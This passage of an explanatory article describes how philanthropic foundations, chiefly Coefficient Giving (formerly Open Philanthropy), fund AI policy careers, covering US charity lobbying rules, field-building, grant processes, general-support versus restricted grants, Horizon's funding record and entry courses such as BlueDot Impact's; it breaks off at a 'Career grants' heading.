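# How foundations fund careers in AI policy

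## AI governance, foundations and what it means to build a field

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, as well as the study of them. People in the field work in legislatures, ministries, standards bodies, universities, think tanks and AI companies. Foundations helped many of them enter it by paying for the course where they learned the subject, the fellowship where they wrote their first paper, or their salary during a first year in a government office.

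The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Grantmakers call this kind of spending field-building. Defenders say it provides a public service that neither markets nor governments were providing, while critics say it lets a few donors choose who advises the state. Judging between these views requires knowing what the jobs are, what the law allows a charity to do in politics, and what the money pays for.

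### The work, and why it is new

An aide who handles AI for a member of Congress usually handles several other subjects too. On an ordinary day she might read a draft bill on chatbots and children, meet with a company's representative and a civil-liberties group, write a one-page memo on how the member should vote, and negotiate wording with another office whose support the bill needs. Before a hearing, she drafts questions for the member to ask witnesses. Little of this work is original research, and much of the skill is in quickly judging which of the people offering advice understand the subject.

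A think-tank researcher works more slowly and on fewer things. *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, a notice for a three-month post in Washington, gives a fair idea of the pace. It comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at the University of Oxford. The fellow spends two weeks exploring the policy landscape and settles on a proposal with a supervisor, then spends the remaining weeks on a report, journal article, op-ed or blog post for readers in policy. Fellows have weekly supervision and meet to comment on one another's drafts. Established researchers also brief officials and answer journalists' questions to get their work read.

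Standards officials write documents that tell engineers and buyers what counts as good practice, including what a word such as "robustness" means, how to test for it, and what a developer should record. In the United States, much of this work happens at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. Officials spend their days drafting, sorting through comments from companies and outside groups, and attending committee meetings where delegates may argue for an hour over a single verb. The standards are mostly voluntary, but legislators and purchasing departments can copy them into binding rules.

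Few people held jobs like these before about 2017, at least under the name of AI. The evidence is indirect and comes largely from people who were building the field. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's director, called scholarly attention to the AI revolution "negligible" in *AI Governance* (2018), the research agenda with which GovAI introduced its subject. In its annual report for the same year, GovAI counted five full-time researchers on its core team and described the field as in its infancy. Dafoe put the wider group at "almost a dozen" in an 80,000 Hours interview from that period, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. He was recruiting, so he had a reason to stress the neglect. His agenda also dealt with extreme risks from advanced systems, while lawyers and computer scientists were already studying facial recognition, privacy and automated decisions under other headings.

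Part of the reason is that such people had little to do. The AI systems then in wide use ranked posts, tagged photographs and translated text, and a legislator's office could leave them to whoever covered privacy or consumer protection. Another reason, according to Dafoe, was that the harms he worried about would fall across borders and on later generations, so nobody who stood to suffer them was in a position to pay for research on preventing them. The field also had no settled way in. Dafoe observed that an aspiring researcher in a mature field needs years to find a way to contribute, whereas getting up to speed in AI governance could still take only several months. Short courses and three-month fellowships became the usual entrance in large part because the field was so young that a few months of study could bring a newcomer close to the limit of what anyone knew.

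Dafoe also distinguished AI governance from AI safety, a neighbouring field that shares many of the same funders. He described safety research as covering technical questions about how to build AI, and governance as covering the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. Funders often report the two together, so it is hard to tell how much of their money goes to policy.

### Foundations, grants and the line at lobbying

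A foundation is a charity that mainly gives money away. American tax law divides charities, called 501(c)(3) organisations after the section of the tax code that exempts them, into private foundations and public charities. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a private foundation typically has one major source of money, such as a family or a company, and mostly makes grants to other charities and to individuals. Public charities include schools, hospitals and organisations that raise money from many sources. Most think tanks and training programmes in AI policy are public charities, and foundations are among their funders.

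In everyday speech, "foundation" also covers organisations that choose grants without owning the money. The main example is Coefficient Giving, which for most of its history worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025).

A grant differs from a contract in who the work is for. Under a contract, the payer buys something for its own use, specifies what it will receive, and can demand its money back if the seller fails to deliver. A funder making a grant instead supports a purpose the recipient already has. The funder may ask for reports and decline to renew the grant, but it does not own the resulting work. For example, a foundation might contract with a consultant for a private briefing on chip exports, but make a grant to a think tank to help more people understand the subject. US law requires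 federal agencies to make much the same distinction, using contracts to buy things for the government and grants to support a public purpose.

According to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a Congressional Research Service guide, no 501(c)(3) organisation may take part in a campaign for or against a candidate for public office, or make lobbying a substantial part of its activities. Congress imposed the lobbying limit in 1934 and the campaign ban in 1954.

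Lobbying in this sense means trying to influence legislation, either by approaching legislators or by urging the public to approach them. It can occur even when nobody names a bill. The definition excludes nonpartisan analysis, testimony that a committee has officially requested, and discussion of broad social issues, though an outsider might call these lobbying. A think tank can publish a balanced study of how other countries license AI models without lobbying, but it is lobbying if its director then calls a senator's office to urge a vote for a licensing bill.

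How much lobbying counts as "substantial" depends on which test a charity uses. By default, the IRS considers all the circumstances and sets no fixed figure. A public charity may instead elect a spending test. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* lists the limit under this test as 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of the charity's spending on its exempt purposes, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A think tank that spends $4 million a year on those purposes could therefore spend $350,000 on lobbying without penalty. It would pay a 25 per cent tax on anything more, and could lose its exemption if it persistently exceeded the limit over four years. Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of eligible charities have elected the spending test, which would leave nearly all of them under the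 vaguer default.

Private foundations face a stricter rule. They cannot elect the spending test, and the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists lobbying first among the expenditures on which a foundation owes tax. But the IRS's *General support grants to public charities* explains that a foundation may make a general-support grant, which the recipient can spend on anything within its mission, to a charity that lobbies, as long as nobody earmarks the money for lobbying. In the agency's example, a charity tells its funder that it tries to influence its state's mental health laws, and the grant stays free of tax even if the charity later spends it on that lobbying.

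A restricted grant ties the money to a named project. According to the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation's grants to such a project in a given year may not exceed the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. If a $500,000 project includes $100,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000.

These limits do not apply to contact with the executive branch unless it concerns legislation. In a letter answering a charity's questions, the IRS (2004) confirmed that the restrictions "have no effect on contact with executive branch officials" over the development of regulations, though the letter gives general information and does not have the force of a ruling. This matters a great deal for AI policy, much of which takes the form of agency rules, standards and executive orders. A foundation can pay a think tank to argue openly for a particular export rule, and can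 also argue for it directly.

Groups that want to lobby without limit usually organise under a different section, 501(c)(4), as social welfare organisations. These may also campaign in elections as long as that is not their primary activity. A private foundation can give to one, but must then make all reasonable efforts to ensure the grant does not pay for lobbying.

These rules do not stop a foundation from paying to educate people who will later write laws. The tax code defines lobbying by attempts to influence legislation, so a course on AI law does not count as lobbying just because a graduate later drafts a statute. Grants that a foundation makes directly to individuals for study or travel have to meet separate conditions. Charitable money funds programmes such as the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in government offices. The legal distinction between lobbying for a bill and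 teaching the people who will handle it does not show how much influence a donor gains by funding the teaching.

### What counts as field-building

Field-building is funding the people, organisations and shared knowledge that a line of work needs, rather than one piece of its output. Bioethics is an example. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes how new medical techniques and research scandals raised ethical questions from the 1960s on, which the medical profession largely declined to take up. Philanthropists paid others to do so. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start the Hastings Center, which hired staff, ran workshops and launched a journal. The Kennedy Foundation set up an institute at Georgetown University in 1971 that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When government commissions and courts needed experts in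 the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were available, and their early influence on law and medical teaching lasted. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84 per cent did.

The money had produced people who were ready when the commissions met, though no funder had ordered a particular ruling. Luke Muehlhauser wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, which was then working out how to approach AI, and he chose his cases partly for their similarity to the young field of AI risk research. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences and professorships, often work. His cases can't show how often, because he also chose them for the quality of their sources, and few people write histories of fields that never got going. Two of the fields he studied, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, struggled.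 Their advocates took their ideas to the public before they had done much technical work, disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, and plausibly stunted their own fields' growth.

*Field Building for Population-Level Change* (Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues, 2020), a study from the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan, defines field-building as the activities or investments that move a field towards impact at scale. It restricts the term to social causes, excluding professions and academic disciplines, and focuses mainly on links between organisations. The restriction fits AI governance badly, because AI governance is a cause, a profession and an area of study. A larger problem is that defining field-building by its results makes it impossible to ask whether it works, since a programme that failed to move a field towards impact at scale would not count as field-building. Defining it by what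 the money buys lets us ask that question. Bridgespan's later *Field Building on Multiple Timescales* comes closer to this, listing a field's knowledge base, actors and infrastructure among the things funders invest in.

Ordinary research grants pay for findings, while field-building grants pay for people to develop expertise. A grant for a study of how to audit AI models fails if the study never appears, but a grant for three people to learn auditing may still succeed if their first study disappoints, because they can keep working in the field. Advocacy funding aims at a decision, such as the passage of a bill, and its work ends when the decision is made. A field is supposed to outlast any one decision, and its members will often disagree about what the decision should be.

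Of the activities close to field-building, recruiting for a movement is the hardest to distinguish from it, because many early funders and staff in AI governance came out of effective altruism. Members of that movement try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers, and its causes include global health, farm animals and the prevention of catastrophes. Dafoe explicitly addressed his agenda to scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who give priority to extreme stakes, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". Open Philanthropy has funded that community as well as AI safety, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes. Recruiters for a movement want people to share its commitments, while a field needs people who can do the work and who argue with one another about it. One test of a programme is how its staff would regard a graduate who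 decided that catastrophic risk was overblown and built a good career in AI policy on that view. Staff who are building a field should count her as a success, even though a recruiter would count her as a loss.

Some of the funding is a borderline case by that test. Coefficient Giving calls what it funds "capacity-building". In its call for applications, as relayed in UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), it asks for projects that bring new people into "work focused on addressing risks from transformative AI", support those already there, or contribute to public discussion of the subject. The funding covers courses and conferences, which any field needs, but it is meant to bring people into work that assumes one set of risks is important. GovAI sets a milder condition in its fellowship notice, asking for a serious interest in helping the world through the transition to advanced AI, and it promises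 a range of political perspectives.

Some grants, such as a scholarship for one student, are hard to classify. Whether a grant counts as field-building depends on what it pays for, not on its size. If the scholarship lets the student take a degree in technology policy and choose her own thesis, it is field-building. If it pays her to write a paper that the funder has specified, it is research funding, whatever the funder calls it. A general scholarship in computer science is neither, because it doesn't prepare her specifically for AI governance.

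Some think tanks, such as GovAI, also train fellows, so the definition of field-building has to apply to the spending rather than to the organisation. A grant restricted to the fellowship is field-building, while a grant restricted to a report is research funding. A general-support grant pays for both in proportions that outsiders don't know, and even the think tank's own accounts may not separate them, because a fellow's paper is both part of her training and part of the institution's output. Any published total for field-building in AI policy therefore depends on how someone decided to count these general-support grants.

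Courses run by campaign groups are even harder to classify. If a course prepares volunteers to telephone legislators about the group's bill, it is part of the campaign. A course counts as field-building if it teaches the subject, including opposing views, and its graduates go on to work for anyone. The group's tax status, 501(c)(3) or 501(c)(4), makes no difference. Muehlhauser reasonably treats advocacy communities as fields too, which funders can build by paying for student clubs and popular media. A course that trains professional AI campaigners who are free to work for any side is therefore also field-building, though some readers may think of the term as politically neutral.

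### Who pays

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it announced that it was changing its name to Coefficient Giving, saying that it now wanted to serve many donors and that it had funded AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It picks causes for their importance, their neglect by other donors and the chance that money will help, as effective altruists do. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026 whose figures are often best guesses, puts its public AI safety grants in 2025 at $400 million, including technical research. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is next at $60 million, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, at $35 million. These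 funders worry chiefly about catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Older foundations came to AI through civil rights, labour and democracy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) reports that Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller have backed research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition, and that the Omidyar Network funds both uses of AI and efforts to regulate it. Some of these foundations have since joined a coalition called Humanity AI.

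### From 2018 to 2026

Dafoe completed a first draft of GovAI's research agenda in July 2017 and issued version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. The agenda covered the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and what ideal governance would look like. In 2018 GovAI's host at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, reported an award of £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy. By 2019 GovAI was running a fellowship to bring new people into the field. The older foundations were building the field too. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received $26 million between 2017 and 2022, and in 2021 Ford, MacArthur and others helped the computer scientist Timnit Gebru start a research institute with $3.7 million. By the summer after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, The Chronicle of Philanthropy was reporting a rise in AI grants from both technology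 billionaires and long-established foundations.

The sums then grew much larger. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before. Its AI governance call, *Request for Proposals*, closed in January 2026 and offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. Its capacity-building call in March put the average grant at about $300,000. GovAI paid its Washington fellows $21,000 for the summer. By September Coefficient Giving had opened *Project Tailwind*, a search for people to found new AI safety organisations. Meanwhile, the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, was closing. *EA Funds Is Launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which announces its successor, reports that the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017.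 They totalled just under $35 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast that in 2026 Coefficient Giving would reach $1 billion on AI safety and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, would give $250 million, after giving nothing in that area the year before. In November, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new public benefit fund, a stake that could be worth around $70 billion.

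## General-support grants to talent organisations

A talent organisation is a nonprofit that mainly trains people or places them in jobs. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the Horizon Fellowship, is one, and GovAI is partly one because it trains fellows as well as doing its own research. These organisations often pay the people they train instead of charging them, so they rely mostly on grants. Whether those grants are general support or restricted affects how far ahead the organisation can plan and how much control the donor keeps.

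### From first contact to renewal

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, the staff member who will handle the grant, called the investigator, picks out a promising organisation, talks to its leaders and writes a short note for senior colleagues. The senior colleagues' early feedback saves the organisation from preparing detailed plans for a grant that is unlikely to be approved.

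The other way to seek a grant is through an open call. The AI governance call that closed on 25 January 2026 began with an expression of interest, a form meant to take no more than an hour. According to *Request for Proposals*, staff looked mainly for a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk from AI and at the applicant's record and judgement. They aimed to reply within three weeks. Successful applicants then spent two to six hours on a full proposal and waited up to three more weeks to learn whether an investigation would follow. Coefficient Giving closed the call so that its staff could spend more time looking for gaps in the field themselves. Organisations unknown to the staff now have one fewer way to reach them, although the separate capacity-building call that UC Santa Cruz circulated in March was still open.

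During the investigation, the grantmaker asks what the organisation wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong and how it would use grants of different sizes. The investigation typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the organisation's time. Complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months. Investigators often know the people they are assessing, because many come from the same community. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires them to disclose relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who are connected to their grantmaking. The legal team may then bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the investigation.

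The investigator then writes a fuller case for senior leaders, who usually decide within a week or two. Some senior staff also have a small pool of money for "discretionary" grants, which have an approval process that Open Philanthropy called "substantially abbreviated".

After this decision, Coefficient Giving generally recommends the grant to Good Ventures, or to a charity such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust, where it has donor-advised funds, rather than paying it directly. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends grants. The sponsor owns the money and makes the final decision, but it rarely refuses. More than 99.5 per cent of the grants that Coefficient Giving's leaders have conditionally approved were funded. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit,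 40 for a foreign one, 50 for an American university and 76 for a foreign university. Adding up the stages, an American nonprofit that applied through the AI governance call with a simple project could expect its money between ten weeks and six months after sending the first form.

Grantees usually don't owe a formal written report. The investigator calls or sends a form about every six months to ask about progress and problems. The law requires written reports for some grants, including grants that involve lobbying and many grants to individuals and foreign organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* advises grantees to spend minimal time on any of these reports that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation collects, because Coefficient Giving's staff typically never see them.

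Before renewing a grant, a funder investigates again and looks more closely at what the organisation did with the last one. The most detailed guide to this stage is Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, though practice in AI may differ. Farm animal groups submit their main achievements, their goals for the next two years and a budget. They may submit a higher and a lower budget, one of which must be no larger than their current one. If the team decides not to renew, it often makes an "exit grant" for one more year at the same annual rate, but it does not promise one. The team that funds capacity-building against global catastrophic risks has also made exit grants. Open Philanthropy recommended one of $582,000 to an organisation called FABRIC, enough for about a year of operations.

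### General support and restricted grants

In April 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $11,510,081 over two years for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on AI standards, computing power and international agreements. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* gives the purpose as general support. The institute could use the money, about $5.8 million a year, to hire researchers, train fellows or rent a bigger office, or it could save some of it.

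A $246,564 grant to Georgetown University is much narrower. Good Ventures describes it as support for a single fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy. If nobody suitable applied, the university could not simply move the money to a different course. Coefficient Giving requires holders of restricted grants to return any money they have not spent or committed by the end date, unless they get an extension.

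Many grants to talent organisations fall between these two. Open Philanthropy gave Pivotal Research £686,000 for its fellowship programmes, leaving it to decide how to run them. It also recommended $461,069 for Training for Good, a European talent organisation, under the heading "Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship". The Vista Institute for AI Policy, which builds up the academic study of AI law, received $846,265 for operating costs and field-building, according to Good Ventures. These grants cover operating costs as well as a particular programme that the donor has in mind.

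A grant's public label can be a poor guide to how tightly it restricts the recipient. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* records $441,613 for field-building, and its *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records $2,800,000 for general support. Both pages contain the same sentence about GovAI's plans to conduct research and "develop a talent pipeline". Good Ventures also records two general-support grants to GovAI in February 2025, totalling $2,995,207, and Open Philanthropy lists another $1 million of general support from November 2024. Of the $7.2 million awarded over these eight months, only 6 per cent was labelled field-building.

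Even a strict restriction may have little effect on how an organisation spends its money. Suppose GovAI had already planned to spend $1 million of unrestricted money on fellowships. It could put the restricted $441,613 towards them and move the same amount of its own money to research. The grant would in effect have funded research, without anyone breaking its terms. A restriction forces an organisation to do more training only if the grant is larger than what it would have spent on training anyway, or if the donor requires the grant to add to existing plans and checks that it does.

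Coefficient Giving sets a higher standard for general support than for project grants. In its AI governance call, it asked for a proven record and future plans close to the organisation's past successes, and it discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. This is reasonable for a donor giving up control over the budget, but it means new talent organisations start on restricted grants, when they have the least money to spare for overheads. The funder was less cautious earlier, when it gave Horizon $11.8 million of general support in the organisation's first year. Coefficient Giving says it funded applications from the call and expects its AI governance giving to grow in 2026, though its closing notice names no recipients.

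### Why talent organisations gain more than most

Restricted grants often pay less than the full cost of the work. Suppose a training project has $1,000,000 of direct costs, such as stipends, teachers and travel. Its share of the organisation's overheads (accounting, rent and management) is another $300,000, or 30 per cent of direct costs. If the funder pays only 10 per cent, or $100,000, towards overheads, the project is $200,000 short. An organisation with three such projects would have to find $600,000 elsewhere.

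Coefficient Giving sets a limit of 10 per cent for universities, which it describes as non-negotiable. It typically allows other organisations 15 per cent, which would leave a gap of $150,000 in this example. The organisation can shrink the gap by charging some shared costs, such as part of an administrator's salary, directly to the project, if the funder allows it. The rest still has to be paid for with unrestricted money.

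The work costs the same under general support. If the same funder gave its $1,100,000 without restriction, the organisation could pay in full for a project with about $846,000 of direct costs. It would train fewer people than planned under the restricted budget, but it would not have to raise $200,000 from someone else.

Any charity with overheads has this problem, but it is worse for talent organisations, partly because they spend so much before anyone has started a job. In 2022, its first year, Horizon spent $222,005, mostly on screening applicants and preparing its fellowship. These costs are hard to charge to a grant for a particular group of fellows, because the organisation has not yet chosen the fellows and will reject most applicants.

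Talent organisations also make commitments to fellows that can outlast a one-year grant. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Horizon's placements last one or two years, and Grantable, a service that compiles grant data, lists a full fellow's pay as $113,000 a year. Offering two years to 20 people at that rate commits an organisation to about $4.5 million, not counting health care or its own staff. An organisation funded only by a one-year project grant would have to offer fewer places or warn fellows that their second year might not be funded.

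Placements can also fall through after a fellowship has begun, for example because an agency freezes hiring or the senator due to host a fellow loses an election. Unrestricted money lets the organisation find the fellow another office or pay her through the gap without first asking the funder, as it would have to under a grant tied to the original placement. Think tanks can manage more easily on restricted grants, because they can offer one donor a study of chip exports and another a study of liability law. But a talent organisation's recruiting and support for former fellows serve every year's intake at once, so few donors would think of them as their own project.

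General support is least useful for building AI policy careers when it goes to established universities, which already have payrolls, classrooms and other income. An unrestricted gift to Georgetown might never be spent on AI policy, so a donor who wants to fund a fellowship there has good reason to specify it in the grant.

### What large unrestricted gifts did elsewhere

Most of the evidence comes from outside AI. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) concludes a three-year study of gifts from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, who gave more than $19 billion in five years to over 2,000 organisations, with no restriction on how or when they spent it. The median gift in the study was $5 million, equal to 77 per cent of the recipient's budget in the year before. The median grant from larger American foundations with staff is $123,000.

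The researchers, at the Center for Effective Philanthropy, sent a survey to more than 1,900 recipients in the summer of 2024, and 813 (43 per cent) responded. They also compared recipients' tax filings with those of up to 1,666 nonprofits that had received nothing from Scott, matched by budget, subject and sources of income.

Two years after the gift, the median recipient's annual spending had grown by nearly 50 per cent, against about 25 per cent in the comparison group. Recipients also had about twice as many months of spending in reserve. Nearly 90 per cent of leaders thought the gift had moderately or significantly strengthened their organisation's long-term finances. About two thirds had hired staff with the money, typically two people, and only 2 per cent of those had not kept the posts. The hiring result is relevant to talent organisations because a common fear about large gifts is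 that the recipient will hire too many people and then dismiss them.

Twenty-eight per cent of leaders expected some or a lot of difficulty covering continuing costs once the gift ran out. Only 15 per cent had already spent all of it.

A more basic weakness for donors choosing between general support and a restricted grant is that the study cannot separate the effect of unrestricted terms from the effect of the money. It compares organisations that received a large unrestricted gift from Scott with organisations that received no gift from Scott. An organisation that receives a gift worth three quarters of its annual budget will probably spend more whatever the terms. Testing the effect of the terms would require a third group that received equally large restricted grants.

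Scott's advisers also looked for stable finances, experienced leaders and a record of results, and the matching cannot fully correct for that. The tax data cover 1,087 recipients before the gift but only 512 two years after it. The claims about better work rest mostly on leaders' judgements of their own programmes, and 32 per cent of those leaders collected no information on the gift's impact on the people they serve. The Center for Effective Philanthropy had received $10 million from Scott, though it paid for the study with other donors' money. The findings on reserves and retained staff are the most useful, because the data on reserves come from tax filings and leaders are unlikely to be wrong about whether they kept their staff.

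Grants in AI policy also run on shorter terms. Coefficient Giving tends to fund organisations for a year or two at a time and then looks again, whereas Scott's recipients could spread the money over a decade. Two other programmes, the Ford Foundation's BUILD and the Ballmer Group's large grants, put time limits on their unrestricted money and are closer in this respect. As Smith Arrillaga and colleagues report, studies of both reached similar results. A five-year analysis for the Ballmer Group found that the usual fears, such as overloaded leaders and weaker fundraising, had by and large not come true. I'd expect

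 the same of well-chosen talent organisations, though that is an inference from other fields.

### Control and dependence

A donor who gives general support cannot require that the money be spent on training, so GovAI could lawfully spend all of its June 2025 grant on research. Coefficient Giving makes up for this by being selective both before the grant, when it asks that an organisation's plans resemble its past work, and at renewal. The grantee can move its budget around for two years, but its leaders know that the same funder will soon review what they did.

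Restrictions on grants are easier to justify for training than for some other work, because the results take so long to appear. A donor can read a think tank's report within months, but may wait five years to learn whether a fellowship produced capable officials. Requiring a certain number of fellows at least ensures that some training happens, but it can also push the organisation to accept weak applicants to fill its places.

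The main danger of a large general-support grant is that the grantee comes to rely on one funder. It can then lose its income when the funder's priorities change, even if its work is good. Coefficient Giving closed a call for projects on AI and forecasting on 7 February 2026. Less than three weeks later, it announced in an update to that *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its whole Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. An exit grant gives an organisation about a year to replace the money, which is not long if no other donor of that size is interested in its field.

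Large gifts can attract other donors or put them off. Half of the leaders in the Scott study found fundraising easier afterwards, and 13 per cent found it harder. Seven per cent said a funder had told them it was stopping its support because of the gift. The organisations in the study worked in fields with many foundations, such as education and health, so a talent organisation in AI policy may find it harder to gain new donors.

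New donors may not bring much independence if they all take the same advice. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* describes a service that recommends grants to other philanthropists, who can fund the grantees directly. More than 20 philanthropists had told Coefficient Giving they were interested in grants like those in the AI governance call. If a grantee has five such donors, a change of mind at Coefficient Giving could affect funding from all five.

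### Horizon's funding record

This funding can be highly concentrated and is hard to trace, as Horizon's case shows. Grantable's profile *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, drawn from funders' tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to the organisation from 2022 to 2024.

| Funder | Amount | Share | Purpose given in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | $11,837,990 | 39% | General support |
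| National Philanthropic Trust | $7,527,232 | 25% | Health |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6,451,344 | 21% | Education |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3,398,603 | 11% | Recipient's exempt purpose |
| Seven others | $859,741 | 3% | Various |

The second, third and fourth funders, which together account for 58 per cent, mostly hold donor-advised funds. Their filings list the sponsoring charity but not the donor who recommended the grant. The stated purposes help little. Horizon trains people for technology policy, but its largest grant from a sponsor is listed under "health".

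Horizon's returns support the Good Ventures figure. Civic Intelligence's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which reproduces the 2022 return, shows revenue of $11,937,990, exactly the Good Ventures grant plus $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a related organisation. Grantable dates the larger grant to 2023, but Horizon already had $11.8 million in cash at the end of 2022.

The rest is harder to match. Horizon reported total revenue of $29.4 million over the three years, including about $950,000 in investment income. That leaves about $28.4 million in contributions, $1.6 million less than the funders reported giving. Differences in accounting years could explain the gap if some grants listed under 2024 reached Horizon in 2025. The Silicon Valley grant is more difficult to explain. It is dated 2022, but Horizon's accounts for that year show too little revenue to include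 it. It also exceeds the $3.9 million in contributions that Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records for 2023. Without that grant, Good Ventures' share would rise from 39 to 50 per cent.

It is also uncertain how much of the money was given on Coefficient Giving's advice. Good Ventures and the Action Fund together gave 40 per cent. Coefficient Giving has donor-advised funds at both the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and if it recommended the grants from both charities, its share would be 86 per cent. But those charities serve many other donors, and the filings do not identify which donors recommended the grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy names Open Philanthropy as Horizon's initial funder, which is consistent with the 2022 return but does not show who recommended the later grants.

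The choice of account also affects whether an American nonprofit can remain a public charity in the long run, which normally requires about a third of its support to come from the public. The usual test counts a private donor's gifts only up to 2 per cent of total support. On that basis, $338,760 of Horizon's 2022 income counted, under 3 per cent, though new charities have five years before the test applies. Coefficient Giving tells grantees that grants from its donor-advised funds count as public support, while those from Good Ventures do not. A charity could therefore pass the test comfortably even if most of its money came on one organisation's recommendation.

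The funders' filings also do not show where the money ended up. In 2023 Horizon made grants of its own, including $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. These three grants made up more than a fifth of its spending that year. Some of Good Ventures' money may therefore have supported fellowships at other organisations.

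Horizon is less exposed to a sudden loss of funding than its donor list suggests. It spent $9.7 million in its first three years, less than the first Good Ventures grant. By the end of 2024 it had $19.9 million in net assets, enough for almost four years at that year's rate of spending. If its largest funder had withdrawn then, Horizon could have paid its current fellows and recruited another group while looking for new donors.

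## Courses, career grants and research fellowships

Talent organisations use their grants to run a talent pipeline, the sequence of courses, grants, fellowships and placements that leads newcomers to jobs in the field. The five stages are first contact, study, a trial of the work, a first job and seniority. Separate organisations run the stages, and people often skip one or do two at once.

First contact with AI policy, through a podcast, a talk or a colleague, should give someone a reason to look further. Study should give them knowledge of the field and perhaps a first piece of writing. The next stage is a trial, usually a fellowship of a few months, in which people show that they can do the work and meet others who might hire them. In a first job they learn how a government office or think tank makes decisions, and after some years they may be able to set their own agenda and supervise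 other people. Career grants support people between these stages by replacing part of the salary they give up to change fields.

People drop out at every stage. Someone who quits a free evening course loses only a few evenings. The most selective stage is entry to the trial fellowships, where GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) each accept about one in 200 applicants. After that, fellows can run out of money before they find a job, and junior staff can stop progressing if no senior colleague has time to train them.

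Dana is a hypothetical applicant, a 38-year-old American who earns $150,000 a year running network security for a group of hospitals. Early in 2026, she hears a podcast about attacks on AI data centres and wonders whether policy work would suit her.

### Courses

Many people begin with BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit founded in 2022 that teaches free online courses. It says it has trained more than 5,000 people and raised $35 million. Its shortest course takes two hours and has no teacher. The longer ones have discussion groups of about eight people, each with a facilitator. BlueDot suggests starting with a 25-hour course on how AI is developing and its risks.

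BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is the course closest to policy work. It takes about 40 hours over six units, and participants can do a unit a day or a unit a week. Each unit has four to five hours of reading and exercises, then a two-hour discussion led by someone who works in the field. BlueDot aims the course partly at engineers who want to know how their skills could inform policy, and requires no technical qualification or earlier course. It covers the most advanced AI systems and leaves out the compliance work that most companies mean by "AI governance".

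A course like this can teach Dana what an export control is and which agencies write AI standards. But employers learn little from it about how she would handle three months of work on an open question, and with thousands of graduates, the certificate does little to distinguish her from other applicants.

GovAI's *U.S. AI Policy Program* is for people who already work in policy but need to learn about AI, such as a congressional aide who knows how a bill moves and has just taken on the subject. It ran from early September to early December 2026, with three hours of reading and two hours of after-work sessions a week. It was free, and those who came in person were given dinner. The programme is small, with 16 people completing a twelve-week remote version in 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

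Dana takes BlueDot's six-week version in the spring. She pays nothing, receives nothing and keeps her salary.

### Career grants

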